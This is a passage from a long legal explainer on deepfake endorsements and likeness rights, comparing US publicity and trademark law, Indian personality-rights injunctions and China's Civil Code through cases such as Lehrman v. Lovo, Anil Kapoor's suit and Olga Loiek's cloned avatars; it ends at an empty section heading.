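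James should find most of these elements easy to prove if the clip was as he describes it. Tranchin's difficulty is consent. Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026) reports that, by her account, she kept ownership of the video under the contract, which allowed EBY one round of reasonable edits. The dispute is therefore about how far her permission went, an issue also faced by actors who license their faces for AI avatars. Besides the right of publicity, Tranchin invokes a California statute on sexually explicit deepfakes, along with defamation, copyright, breach of contract and several other claims.

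Section 3344 requires no consent for a use in connection with news, public affairs, a sports broadcast or "any political campaign". If a campaign to legalise sports betting had made the locker-room video, James would have needed a different legal claim. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that California does forbid campaigns to use a person's signature without authority. A campaign that forged James's signature on a leaflet would break that rule, but section 3344 would not stop it from using a fake video of him to deliver the same message.

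Defendants can also rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. California courts ask whether the defendant has *transformed* the likeness by adding enough expression of their own to make it raw material for something new. This defence failed at an early stage for the Ukrainian maker of Reface, an app that swaps users' faces into pictures of other people. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, had sued the company under section 3344. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that a jury could find the results insufficiently transformed, because they allegedly still showed Young in the role he was known for, as Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) explains. The defence is even less likely to succeed for a fake endorsement, since the advertiser wants viewers to see the person they already know.

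### A star and a teacher

A plaintiff who wins under section 3344 receives the greater of $750 or their actual damages, plus any profits from the use that those damages do not already include. To establish the profits, the plaintiff must prove the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the defendant must prove its expenses. A court may add punitive damages.

Suppose a mattress company makes two fake video testimonials, one with a film star and one with a schoolteacher whose photographs it found online. The star would have charged $2 million, while the teacher would have accepted $300 for a morning's modelling. The star's lawyers can show that her video brought in $400,000 of sales, and the company proves $250,000 of deductible expenses. The teacher can't link any sales to her face, because any other pleasant stranger would have sold as many mattresses.

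| Invented example | Film star | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fee | $2,000,000 | $300 |
| Greater of the lost fee or $750 | $2,000,000 | $750 |
| Profit due to the use | $150,000 | $0 |
| Total before punitive damages and legal costs | $2,150,000 | $750 |

The teacher cannot multiply her $750 by the number of people who saw the video. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a man's name on about 14,000 certificates without his permission. He asked for $750 per certificate, or more than $10 million, but the California Court of Appeal allowed him a single payment of $750.

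She might recover more by proving distress, since actual damages can include it. If a jury awarded her $10,000 for being humiliated in front of her pupils, she would receive that instead of the $750. But the statute awards legal fees to whichever side wins, so she would risk having to pay the company's legal bill as well as her own, and most people in her position would probably not sue.

People who aren't famous have sometimes had more success suing as a group. In 2011 Facebook users sued over "Sponsored Stories", which turned a user's "like" of a brand into an advertisement shown to that user's friends. The judge accepted that a friend's endorsement can have market value even when the friend isn't famous. Facebook settled for $20 million, and each person who filed a claim received about $15.

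Removal may also be more urgent than money. Since January 2026, section 3344 has given defendants two business days to obey a judge's order to take a likeness down, unless the order says otherwise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 683*, an analysis of the bill that added the rule, shows that the deadline can apply to temporary orders made before trial. The rule would not have helped James much with the original post, which PlayVision removed itself, and an order against PlayVision wouldn't automatically bind the strangers who reposted the clip.

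### Why fame matters to false endorsement

The main federal claim comes from the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute. Section 43(a) makes a business liable if it uses a name, symbol or similar device in a way likely to confuse people about whether someone else sponsors or approves its goods. Courts treat a celebrity's identity as something like a trademark, but they consider how well the product's intended customers recognize the person instead of how strong the mark is.

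This makes fame close to a requirement. A viewer who doesn't recognise the teacher learns nothing about who approves of the mattress, and so can't be confused about it. But fame within the right group may be enough, and Tranchin's followers know her well even if most people don't. A Lanham Act claim would be difficult for her because she did endorse EBY, and her objection is to how the company made her do it.

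Using a person's name without their picture can be enough to support a claim. Lynette Woodard, who played for the Harlem Globetrotters, sued the team after it sold a "Lynette" sweatsuit, which she says falsely implied her endorsement. Proskauer's *Harlem Globetrotters Playing Defense in NIL Suit* describes how she combined her false endorsement claim with right of publicity claims under New York and California law. James's case has the same structure, which explains why he wants the app renamed as well as the video removed.

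A clear notice that the man in the locker room is AI-generated and that James has no connection with the app would weaken a federal claim under the Lanham Act, perhaps fatally, because that claim depends on confusion. The state claim under section 3344 would survive the notice because it does not require confusion, and depends on whether the company used his likeness to advertise and whether he agreed. On this point the state right matches the dignity objection better, since that objection also survives a label.

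### Cloned voices and the companies that sell them

*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) involves two people whose voices are valuable but not famous. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They say the buyers assured them the recordings were for research or internal tests. The buyers worked for Lovo, a California company that sells synthetic speech, and the actors allege that Lovo then offered its customers clones of their voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

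In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken of the Manhattan federal court decided which claims could go forward, assuming for that purpose that the actors' account was true. He dismissed the Lanham Act claims, reasoning that a trademark identifies the source of a product, while these voices were the product itself. Lovo's customers wanted a good narrator and did not know who Lehrman was. He also dismissed most of the copyright claims, because copyright protects a particular recording but lets others imitate the speaker's voice. A claim about the use of Sage's actual recordings survived.

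The two little-known actors did better under state law than under federal trademark law. Oetken allowed their claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection statutes. He also allowed their claim under the state's 1903 privacy statute, which was passed because Abigail Roberson lost her case over a flour poster. He held that the statute's modern wording on "voice" can cover an AI clone.

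Lovo had dealt with the actors itself, but other toolmakers only supply software, and their customers decide whom to copy. Tennessee addressed this in the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024. The act makes a person liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular individual's likeness or voice without authorisation. Its definition of a voice also includes a simulation, which removes the problem Midler had with California's statute. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them.

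The words "primary purpose" will exclude many tools. A website that offers a ready-made clone of one country singer seems to fall within them. A general video model probably doesn't, because imitating James is only one of its many uses, although such a model is the more likely source of the next fake advertisement. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* records Young's allegation that the Reface app itself exploited his image, which allowed him to sue its maker under California's ordinary advertising statute instead.

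### Why so many victims recover nothing

Most people in Hanks's position never reach the question of damages. There are no good official figures for fake endorsements alone, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, counted $12.5 billion in reported losses to fraud of every kind in 2024. In October 2025 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 63 advertisers behind scams on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the scams used deepfakes of politicians to offer non-existent government benefits. The 63 advertisers had together spent about $49 million on advertising with Meta, which owns both platforms.

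A month later Reuters reported that Meta had projected, in internal documents from late 2024, that about a tenth of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. The estimate covers far more than deepfakes, but it suggests why victims would like to sue the platforms.

Scam advertisers are hard to sue. PlayVision has a registered company, two named founders and a well-known investor, while a typical scam advertiser has a disposable account and a payment card that may be stolen. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform hand over its records, but those records often lead to someone abroad. An American court can hear the case only if the defendant has a sufficient connection to the place where the court sits, and a foreign court may still decline to enforce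 the judgment. Reface's Ukrainian maker defended itself in court because it had a real business to protect, but fraud rings usually have no such business.

Federal law can block a claim against the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. It makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that phrase includes a state's right of publicity.

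In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that hosted or processed payments for websites that had allegedly stolen its pictures. The publisher had acquired the models' publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only *federal* intellectual property. It reasoned that states define publicity rights in very different ways and that an online service could not plan around all of them. So in the western states, section 230 blocks most publicity claims against platforms.

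The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reached the opposite result in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, without her knowledge, and the picture appeared on Facebook in an advertisement for a dating service. The court held, by two votes to one, that a state's publicity law can count as intellectual property law, so section 230 did not protect Facebook from her claim.

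Hepp won this point because the court treated her right as a kind of property. If she had described the same injury as an invasion of privacy, as Warren and Brandeis would have, the exception would not have applied. Rothman's objection to treating publicity as intellectual property may be right in principle, but a victim suing a platform gives up her best argument if she accepts it.

Hepp's victory removed the platform's immunity, but a plaintiff must still show that the platform itself violated the right of publicity. California's section 3344 exempts the owners of an advertising medium unless they knew that the use was unauthorised, so a victim there would have to prove knowledge even if section 230 disappeared.

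Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has tried to get around section 230. He sued Meta in California over many fake investment advertisements that used his likeness. He argued that Meta's software had helped to assemble and improve the advertisements, which would make the material partly Meta's. In June 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage. The argument seems likely to grow stronger as platforms offer advertisers more generative tools.

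### A disclosure law for people who don't exist

New York has also passed a law on AI performers in advertisements, which took effect in June 2026. An advertiser who knows that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" must disclose this conspicuously or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not cover a fake LeBron James, because it defines a synthetic performer as an AI-generated figure, such as an invented woman who praises a face cream, that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer.

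This makes some sense, because New York already required consent to use a real person's likeness, and a label does not replace consent. The new law protects customers, and human models who might lose work, but a person whose face an advertiser has copied cannot collect any money under it.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of large generative AI systems to embed hidden information in the images, video and audio their tools produce, so that people can check where a file came from. The requirement applies regardless of who appears in the file, so it covers replicas of real people, but it gives them no right to refuse the use of their likeness.

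### What a missed fee leaves out

The US Supreme Court said in 1977 that the right of publicity protects people's financial interest in their work, "having little to do with protecting feelings or reputation" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1836*, 2024). The case concerned a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. On that view, PlayVision's wrong was failing to pay James, and a court could remedy it by ordering the company to pay what James would have charged.

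Compensation based on market value fits badly with people who would have refused to appear in the advertisement. The singer Tom Waits had publicly refused to make commercials because he thought they compromised an artist. In 1988, Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired an impressionist to imitate his gravelly voice in a radio advertisement for corn chips. Waits sued, and the jury awarded him $100,000 for the market value of his services, which he had never been willing to sell. It also awarded $200,000 for the injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, $75,000 for harm to his professional standing, and $2 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld these awards in 1992.

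American law can award damages for the personal side of the injury, and Waits received twice the fee for it. But those damages compensated him for being upset. A man who wasn't bothered by the same advertisement, or never heard it, could have claimed only the hypothetical fee, although on Kirkpatrick's account the agency would have wronged him just as much. Tranchin's deepfake claim partly avoids this problem because the California statute she relies on lets a victim choose statutory damages, which start at $1,500 and can reach six figures if the defendant acted with malice. The legislature evidently thought a sexual fake was a serious wrong whatever the victim's modelling rate. It has made no similar judgement about a fake endorsement, for which the minimum is still $750.

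The right also covers only commercial uses. In 2025 James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to the makers of an AI tool that people had used to create videos of NBA stars, including some that showed James pregnant, according to 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company Making Pregnant Videos*. Many people would find the pregnancy videos more degrading than a picture of him reading betting odds. But the videos weren't advertisements, so his large endorsement fees would help him much less in a suit against the people who made them.

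A court order comes closer to addressing the dignity objection, because it would recognize James's right to refuse the endorsement. If he gets one, PlayVision will have to stop using his face and voice no matter how much it offers to pay, and he won't have to show that he was hurt. The teacher could seek the same order under the same statute if she could find the advertiser and afford a lawyer.

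## Indian film stars and court orders that protect personality

Within days of suing, Indian film stars have often obtained the kind of court order LeBron James is seeking. The actor Anil Kapoor, best known abroad for *Slumdog Millionaire*, won such an order from the Delhi High Court on 20 September 2023, before the sellers he was suing had filed any defence.

Justice Prathiba Singh set out Kapoor's varied complaints in *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023). One company charged fees on the pretence that it could book him as a motivational speaker. Others sold face masks, key chains, forged autographs, ringtones of his film dialogue, and T-shirts printed with "Jhakaas", a Marathi slang word for "fantastic" that he had made popular. He also complained of fake pornography and of AI material that included pictures of him as cartoon characters and videos that merged his face with those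 of actresses, among them Katrina Kaif and the late Sridevi.

Singh barred sixteen named defendants from commercially exploiting his name, face, voice or other aspects of his persona, with AI or by other means. She ordered unknown people to stop spreading the videos at 44 listed web addresses. She also told internet providers to take the links down immediately, and the government to block those links and any others carrying pornographic videos of him.

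Nineteen of the 44 addresses on the list are shop listings, fifteen are short YouTube videos and only two are on pornographic sites. The rest include several pages of GIFs, a discussion forum and a 2014 post on what looks like a blog about Sridevi.

In April 2024 another judge, Sanjeev Narula, made the ban permanent against ten defendants who had never filed a defence. Kapoor gave up his claim for damages against them, and had already settled with two others. *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2024) left the claim over the AI cartoons for a later hearing, and no ruling on it seems to have been reported since. Narula also corrected a mistake by Singh, who had ordered the transfer of three website addresses to Kapoor before the people who had registered them had a chance to respond.

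### The Bachchans and the 72-hour deadline

Two years later, the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, brought separate suits. Justice Tejas Karia issued an order in her case on 9 September 2025 and in his the next day.

In *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v. Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025), the actress complained about a website that posed as her official one and about sellers of T-shirts and mugs. A business called Aiswarya Nation Wealth had put her picture on its letterhead and named her as its chairman. A chatbot made sexual remarks in her name, and two YouTube channels showed deepfakes of her, some in what her lawyers called inappropriate scenarios with other celebrities. Her husband's suit named nine sellers or shopping sites, which offered items such as stickers and supposedly signed posters, and five YouTube channels that made AI videos of him.

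Both also sued Google, which owns YouTube, and unknown defendants under the name "John Doe" or its Indian equivalent, "Ashok Kumar". Karia gave Google and a shopping platform 72 hours after receiving notice to remove the listed pages, and seven days to hand over what they knew about the people behind them. In the husband's case, the Delhi High Court (2025) set the same 72-hour limit for the individual sellers and let him send the order to other companies hosting listed pages.

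These orders are broader than Kapoor's. Singh's ban on the named defendants targeted commercial uses, while Karia forbade the use of the couple's likenesses for commercial gain, personal gain "and / or otherwise". He also banned AI content that dilutes their public persona. A fan who makes a deepfake and earns nothing from it could therefore be in breach.

Both orders were to last until the next hearing, listed for 15 January 2026, and no final judgment in either suit seems to have been reported by early December. Temporary orders like these can last a long time. Abhishek's father, Amitabh Bachchan, won one in November 2022 without the other side present. Nearly four years later, the judge told him to come to court himself if he wanted to continue against anyone who had not settled (Jha, *Delhi High Court asks Amitabh Bachchan to appear personally*). In November 2026 he obtained a final judgment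 against several defendants (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants*).

### How privacy became a claim against a T-shirt seller

India has no statute that expressly creates personality rights, so judges have derived them from other law. They start with Article 21 of the Constitution, which bars the state from depriving anyone of life or personal liberty except by lawful procedure. The Supreme Court has long read "life" to include a life with dignity. In *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), a case about a prisoner's life story, it held that Article 21 also contains a right to privacy.

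A constitutional right against the state does not obviously help against a private seller who uses someone's likeness on merchandise. *Rajagopal* addressed this by treating privacy as both a constitutional right and an ordinary tort claim for damages. The tort covers anyone who uses a person's name or likeness without consent for advertising "or non-advertising" purposes. That is much broader than the New York and California statutes, and on its face it would cover a political deepfake.

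The stars' lawyers also bring claims that protect their clients' commercial interests. Passing off is a common-law claim against a trader who misleads customers about where goods come from or who has endorsed them, much like a false endorsement claim in the United States. Copyright protects film footage and dialogue, and performers have separate rights in their recorded performances. Copyright and performers' rights work well against a ringtone cut from a film, but less well against a newly generated face that copies no particular recording.

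The constitutional argument matters most when a star wants a quick order. An Indian court will grant an interim injunction, a temporary ban pending trial, if the plaintiff has a plausible case, would lose more from a refusal than the defendant would from a ban, and faces harm that money could not repair later. Money can make up for a lost endorsement fee, but in both Singh and Karia the court found the harm irreparable because it also affected the star's right to live with dignity.

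Singh listed a person's "right to live with dignity within a social structure" beside the rights to privacy and to earn a living. Karia separated commercial injury from injury to dignity more clearly. Unauthorised use can violate a person's right to stop others from exploiting their identity for money, and it can also violate their privacy, which undermines their dignity.

Neither judge had to decide whether injury to dignity would be enough by itself to justify an order, because all three actors also alleged lost income, confused customers and damaged reputations. Karia came closest to deciding this when he traced personality rights to a person's autonomy to permit or refuse use of their likeness. By that reasoning, a flattering deepfake with a clear label could still be unlawful, as Kirkpatrick would want. But Karia then justified the order partly by Rai Bachchan's fame and consumers' trust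 in brands she endorses, neither of which an unknown person could show.

### Sushant Singh Rajput and rights that end at death

Two months before Justice Singh's order, a third judge of the same court, Justice C. Hari Shankar, ruled on a dead actor's rights in *Krishna Kishore Singh v. Sarla A Saraogi & Ors* (2023). Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020, and a film called *Nyay: The Justice* was based on his life and death. His father, Krishna Kishore Singh, asked the court to stop a website from streaming it. Justice Hari Shankar refused. He held that Rajput's rights of privacy, publicity and personality "died with the death of SSR", and that the father had not relied on any right of his own.

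This was an interim ruling about a film. Hari Shankar also relied on the constitutional protection of free expression and on the fact that the film drew on press reports nobody had challenged. He left the father's claim for damages open. The case therefore does not settle how a court would treat an advertiser's deepfake of Rajput selling shoes, but his reasoning about inheritance would apply to that too.

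He followed a Madras High Court decision about films on the late politician Jayalalithaa, which held that heirs cannot inherit a reputation as they would a house. This makes sense if the right exists to protect dignity, which people can't sell or leave to their children. The American right of publicity often survives death because it resembles property, so a legal system that takes the injury to the person more seriously may protect the dead less.

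It doesn't have to, as Germany's ten-year rule on relatives' consent shows. Hari Shankar saw no such role for Rajput's father.

Parts of his judgment are also hard to reconcile with the principle behind it. He accepted that publicity rights protect a "proprietary interest" in a person's public image. He also discussed, without disapproval, a 2012 case in which the jewellery and watch company Titan could sue over an advertisement because Amitabh Bachchan had assigned the company his rights. If a living star can transfer the commercial part of his persona to a company, it is not obvious why a dead star's father cannot inherit it. The International Lawyers Network, in *Delhi High Court holds that personality rights of deceased persons are not heritable*, calls the question of inheritance "not entirely settled".

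If the vegan campaigner from the sausage advertisement had been Indian, then on Hari Shankar's view her children could not sell her personality rights to the company. Arbel and Lopez's respondents would probably want that restriction. But the company would not need to buy the rights, and the children could not use them to stop the video if they hated it.

This had an odd result in Kapoor's case. Some of the fakes he complained about also showed Sridevi, who had died in 2018, and the court could act against them because Kapoor was in them too and was alive to sue. Singh also said that Kapoor's likeness deserved protection partly because his family and friends would not like to see it misused, a reason Rajput's father could have given for protecting his son's.

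### Satire, fans and people nobody has heard of

When a judge hears only the star's lawyers, a comedian whose video is on the list has no chance to defend it before the judge rules. The error over Kapoor's website addresses was easy to correct, but a video taken down for two years has probably lost its audience. Orders against unknown defendants make the problem worse, because a video's maker may not learn of the case until the platform removes the video.

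Singh accepted that the law protects news, satire and genuine criticism of famous people, but only until the speech "crosses a line" and tarnishes the person. Much satire, however, is meant to tarnish somebody. She thought some people might regard a picture of Gandhi with a gun as satire, but that society in general would find it offensive. Karia's orders contain no express exception for satire.

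Judges disagree more deeply about whether courts should grant these bans at all. Hari Shankar read *Rajagopal* to mean that someone who objects to a publication about them should sue for damages afterwards and cannot have it stopped, even if it is defamatory. Singh cited the same case when she granted Kapoor's order but did not mention Hari Shankar's judgment. The two judgments are partly compatible, because a film about a public controversy has a stronger claim to free speech than a face mask or fake pornography, but many YouTube videos fall somewhere in between.

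Hari Shankar also rejected the idea of special "celebrity rights". He thought that personality rights belong to everyone, and that the law should not become "a vehicle to promote celebrity culture". In practice, famous people have brought most of the lawsuits. Singh's order lists fourteen lawyers for Kapoor. A schoolteacher with the same complaint would struggle to afford legal representation.

By 2026 some judges in Delhi had become more cautious. At a July hearing on AI-altered pictures of the cricketer Abhishek Sharma, Justice Jyoti Singh spoke of a "thin line" between defamation and personality rights. *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026), by the news agency ANI, also reports that Meta's lawyer objected to extending these rights to all unfavourable content. The worry is that a plaintiff could avoid the defences to defamation, such as truth, by presenting the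 claim as one about personality rights.

In August, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani ruled in a suit by the actress Janhvi Kapoor, Sridevi's daughter. He ordered the removal of obscene material and of content that directly made money from her persona, but refused to ban fan pages. Srivastava reports in *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together* that he then chose her suit and two others to work out the limits of personality rights. He compared himself to a sculptor who chips away whatever is not a personality right to see what remains. When lawyers asked him to remove fan accounts, he asked whether the court should ban fans altogether.

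Bhambhani appointed Gautam Bhatia as *amicus curiae*, an independent lawyer who assists the court. Bhatia suggested that fame should matter when a plaintiff claims a commercial interest in their image, but not when the claim rests on privacy, defamation or dignity. This seems right, and it would treat the schoolteacher the same as a film star for the part of the claim that matters most to her. *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in October Bhatia also criticised free-standing "personality rights" claims that come with broad orders against unknown people, and asked the court to protect satire, memes and fan work.

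### The 2026 labelling rules

India's government has also regulated synthetic media through amendments to its Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026. The amendments cover computer-made or altered audio, pictures and video that look authentic and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They exempt routine editing, such as colour correction.

A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that identifies its origin. The service may not let users remove the label or the data. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label it if it is. A platform that knowingly ignores these duties risks losing its legal protection against claims over users' posts. Like California's AI Transparency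 Act, these rules give the person portrayed no right to refuse.

The amendments also shortened removal deadlines. A platform now has three hours to act on a court order or a valid government notice, compared with 36 before and the 72 that Karia gave Google. If someone complains that a post shows them naked or impersonates them, including with a morphed image, the platform has two hours. The person complaining doesn't have to be famous or go to court, so this rule may help the schoolteacher more than anything Kapoor won. The two-hour deadline also gives the platform very little time to work out whether the video is a parody.

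## A Ukrainian student cloned to sell Russian goods in China

Olga Loiek was less famous than the film stars who sued in Delhi. She was a 20-year-old Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania who had opened her YouTube channel only in November 2023, according to Ke (2024), in *Ukrainian woman gets deepfaked to find Chinese husbands, sell Russian goods*. Her videos were about mental health and her views on life. Soon after she opened the channel, followers began telling her they had seen her on Chinese social media.

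On Chinese platforms, Loiek's clones appeared as a Russian called Natasha, Anna or Grace, depending on the platform. Loiek speaks no Mandarin, so she used Google Translate to find out what they were saying. VOA's *Ukrainian YouTuber Finds Her AI Clone Selling Russian Goods on Chinese Internet* reports that the clones praised Chinese history and the friendship between China and Russia, and said that Russian women wanted Chinese husbands. One promised that such wives would cook and wash the dishes every day. Most of the accounts then directed viewers to an online shop for Russian goods.

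Reports of the scale differ, partly because they count different things. The South China Morning Post's *Deepfake* describes dozens of accounts with between 1,000 and 150,000 followers each, though it also mentions Loiek browsing hundreds of them. VOA reports several dozen videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the video site Bilibili. Shine's *Ukrainian influencer says Russian beauty popular in China stole her face* reports more than 140,000 followers for a single "Natasha" account. In June 2024 the Reuters journalist Diviggiano reported in *In China, AI transformed Ukrainian YouTuber into a Russian* that the accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers and tens of thousands of dollars in sales.

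Some of the Bilibili videos carried the logo of HeyGen, a Los Angeles company that sells AI avatars. HeyGen's rules forbid avatars of real people without their explicit consent, and its official tutorial shows users submitting a video in which the person agrees. VOA could not establish how anyone bypassed this requirement, but it found a Bilibili tutorial that taught people to use HeyGen with a clip of Loiek.

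Loiek complained to the platforms and heard nothing for several weeks, Shine reports. On 29 January 2024 she posted a video called "Somebody cloned me in China". Her subscribers sent complaints too, and the platforms eventually took down about a dozen of the accounts, but other videos stayed up.

She found it almost funny that somebody was profiting from her face when she hadn't yet made a dollar from YouTube. But her double was also thanking China for standing by Russia, while her own family in Ukraine had to hide during Russian air raids. She called this "infuriating" in her video, and told Diviggiano that "these are things I would never say in life".

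### One video, two purposes

The sellers also took other women's faces. *Looking for Love in China*, by Li, a researcher at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes a fake account with the face of the Swedish influencer Lana Blakely, and others built from Columbia University law professor Katharina Pistor's lectures and interviews. Pistor's doubles also claimed to be Russian. They praised the Chinese army, warned Chinese men against looking for wives in Vietnam or Myanmar, and took orders for Russian products.

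Li places the videos in a long tradition of Chinese propaganda that uses admiring foreigners. That describes their content well, but nobody has shown that the Chinese government made them, and Loiek does not know who did. The motive could have been money alone, since a patriotic audience may be more willing to buy Russian sweets. Some of the avatars used the political message to sell the goods, presenting the purchase as a way to support Russia in the war.

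American law would be an awkward fit for these videos. New York's 1903 statute covers advertising and trade, so it could apply to a speech about Russian friendship with a shopping link underneath, but probably not to the same speech without the link.

This gap has become more important. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that has been using real influencers' faces to inflame the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August and early November 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million plays. Its operators take a clip of a real person, replace the voice and redraw the mouth. They used one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six scripts. In one he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another he appears to describe Canada building a future beyond the United States. The accounts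 have no visible way of making money, so a law limited to commercial use would help Jikh very little.

Loiek's obscurity is also a problem for a false endorsement claim under US trademark law, which depends on viewers recognising the person. Natasha's customers had never heard of Loiek and attributed the praise for Russia to a fictional woman, so most of them presumably formed no belief about Loiek.

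The case also challenges the idea that a fake endorsement is wrong because it attributes a commitment to someone. Only people who knew Loiek's face attributed the clone's views to her, and she had to correct them publicly. Kirkpatrick's account explains her complaint more easily, because it concerns who has authority to make new performances with her face, whatever name the performer uses. A modelling fee would be a strange remedy, because Loiek could set a price for selling sweets but hardly for taking the other side in a war against her own country.

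### Image and voice in the Civil Code

As written, Chinese law deals with most of these difficulties. The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) devotes a book to personality rights and grounds them partly in "personal liberty and human dignity". People can license their image but cannot waive, transfer or bequeath the underlying right, so a company could not buy it outright, which Rothman fears could happen under American law.

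Article 1018 gives everyone, famous or not, a right to their likeness, which it defines as an external image by which others can identify them. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing someone's image without consent, and specifically forbids "falsifying other's image by utilizing information technology". The 1986 statute that the Code replaced prohibited using a person's portrait for profit. Article 1019 drops the profit condition, so Loiek would have a claim even if Natasha had not been used to sell anything.

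The exceptions in article 1020 cover reasonable uses such as teaching, unavoidable news reporting, the lawful work of state bodies and the protection of the public interest. A sweet shop fits none of them. (Neither does satire, at least expressly, so a Chinese comedian with a deepfake would have to argue that it served the public interest.)

The remedies also suit an injury to dignity. A victim can demand an apology, and no limitation period applies to that demand. If the wrongdoer refuses, the court may publish the judgment at the wrongdoer's expense. Article 997 lets a court order someone to stop before the harm becomes irreparable. For Loiek, a correction on the platforms where Natasha had followers might have been worth more than damages.

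Article 1023 extends the rules on likeness to voices. The Beijing Internet Court applied it to AI on 23 April 2024, in a case that WIPO (2025), the UN's intellectual property agency, summarises. A voice actor named Yin had made a recording for one company, which passed it to a second, which used it to build software that could read any text in Yin's voice. The second company sold the software to a third, which repackaged it for its own customers. Yin found out after hearing the voice in strangers' short videos.

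The court held that Yin's rights extended to the AI voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, could connect it with Yin by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. It ordered the two software companies to apologise. The company that supplied the recording and the one that cloned the voice had to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) between them, less than half what Yin had asked for. The third company owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to think the voice was licensed. Nobody appealed, so the ruling is final, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

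Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non infringement of personality rights by AI voice* explains that permission to use a recording does not include permission to clone the speaker. It also discusses a later case in which a Chinese court found that an AI voice infringed nobody's rights, so these claims can fail. Loiek's voice claim would be harder than Yin's. The clone might keep her timbre, but it cannot copy how she pronounces a language she does not speak, so her face is much better evidence.

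China also had rules on "deep synthesis", its official term for technologies such as face and voice generation. They took effect in January 2023, a year before she found the videos, and require consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edits. They apply to both service providers and the companies that supply the technology. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation, notes that the rules may cover short-video platforms and AI dubbing.

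### Qiao Renliang and the rights of relatives

In March 2024, nearly seven weeks after Loiek posted her video, the family of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, who had taken his own life in 2016, objected to a clip of him. In it, his likeness told his fans and parents that he had not really gone and was living peacefully in retirement. His father, Qiao Kangqiang, said nobody had asked the family and that the videos were "rubbing salt into his wound".

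The clip looked like a tribute, but SCMP's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son* reports that the account behind it charged 588 yuan ($83) to "resurrect" a customer's relative and was recruiting students to learn the technique. Other accounts used dead stars to advertise the same service. So the singer was endorsing a product here too, though he never mentioned it. The maker removed all the celebrity videos on the day the father spoke out, but kept advertising.

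Article 994 of the Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents bring a claim if someone harms the dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour or privacy. Other close relatives can claim only if the dead person has no spouse or children and both parents have died. The article sets no time limit comparable to Germany's ten years.

Chinese law gives a dead person's relatives a claim of their own, although they cannot inherit personality rights. Sushant Singh Rajput's father lost in Delhi because Justice Hari Shankar held that these rights cannot be inherited.

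Several lawyers told Chen and Zheng (2024), in *Chinese Boom in AI-Generated Clips of Dead, Living Stars May Be Illegal*, that making such videos probably broke the law. Qiao's family does not seem to have sued, so no court decided whether an affectionate message "harms" a likeness. The public objection still had some effect. Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI* reports that the Qiao videos were removed but many similar ones remained. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, could not confirm that every copy had been removed.

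Article 994 provides a remedy only if the relatives object. Under Chinese law, the children of the vegan campaigner in the sausage advertisement would have the right to sue, but they accepted the company's fee. The article does not let her friends or followers sue in their place.

Relatives can also disagree or deceive one another. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported the case of an 80-year-old woman with a heart condition whose son had died in a car accident. The family hid his death from her and hired a technician, who used face-swapping and voice cloning to pose as him on video calls. As his parent, she was among those entitled to object under article 994, but she did not know he was dead.

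### Labels and digital humans

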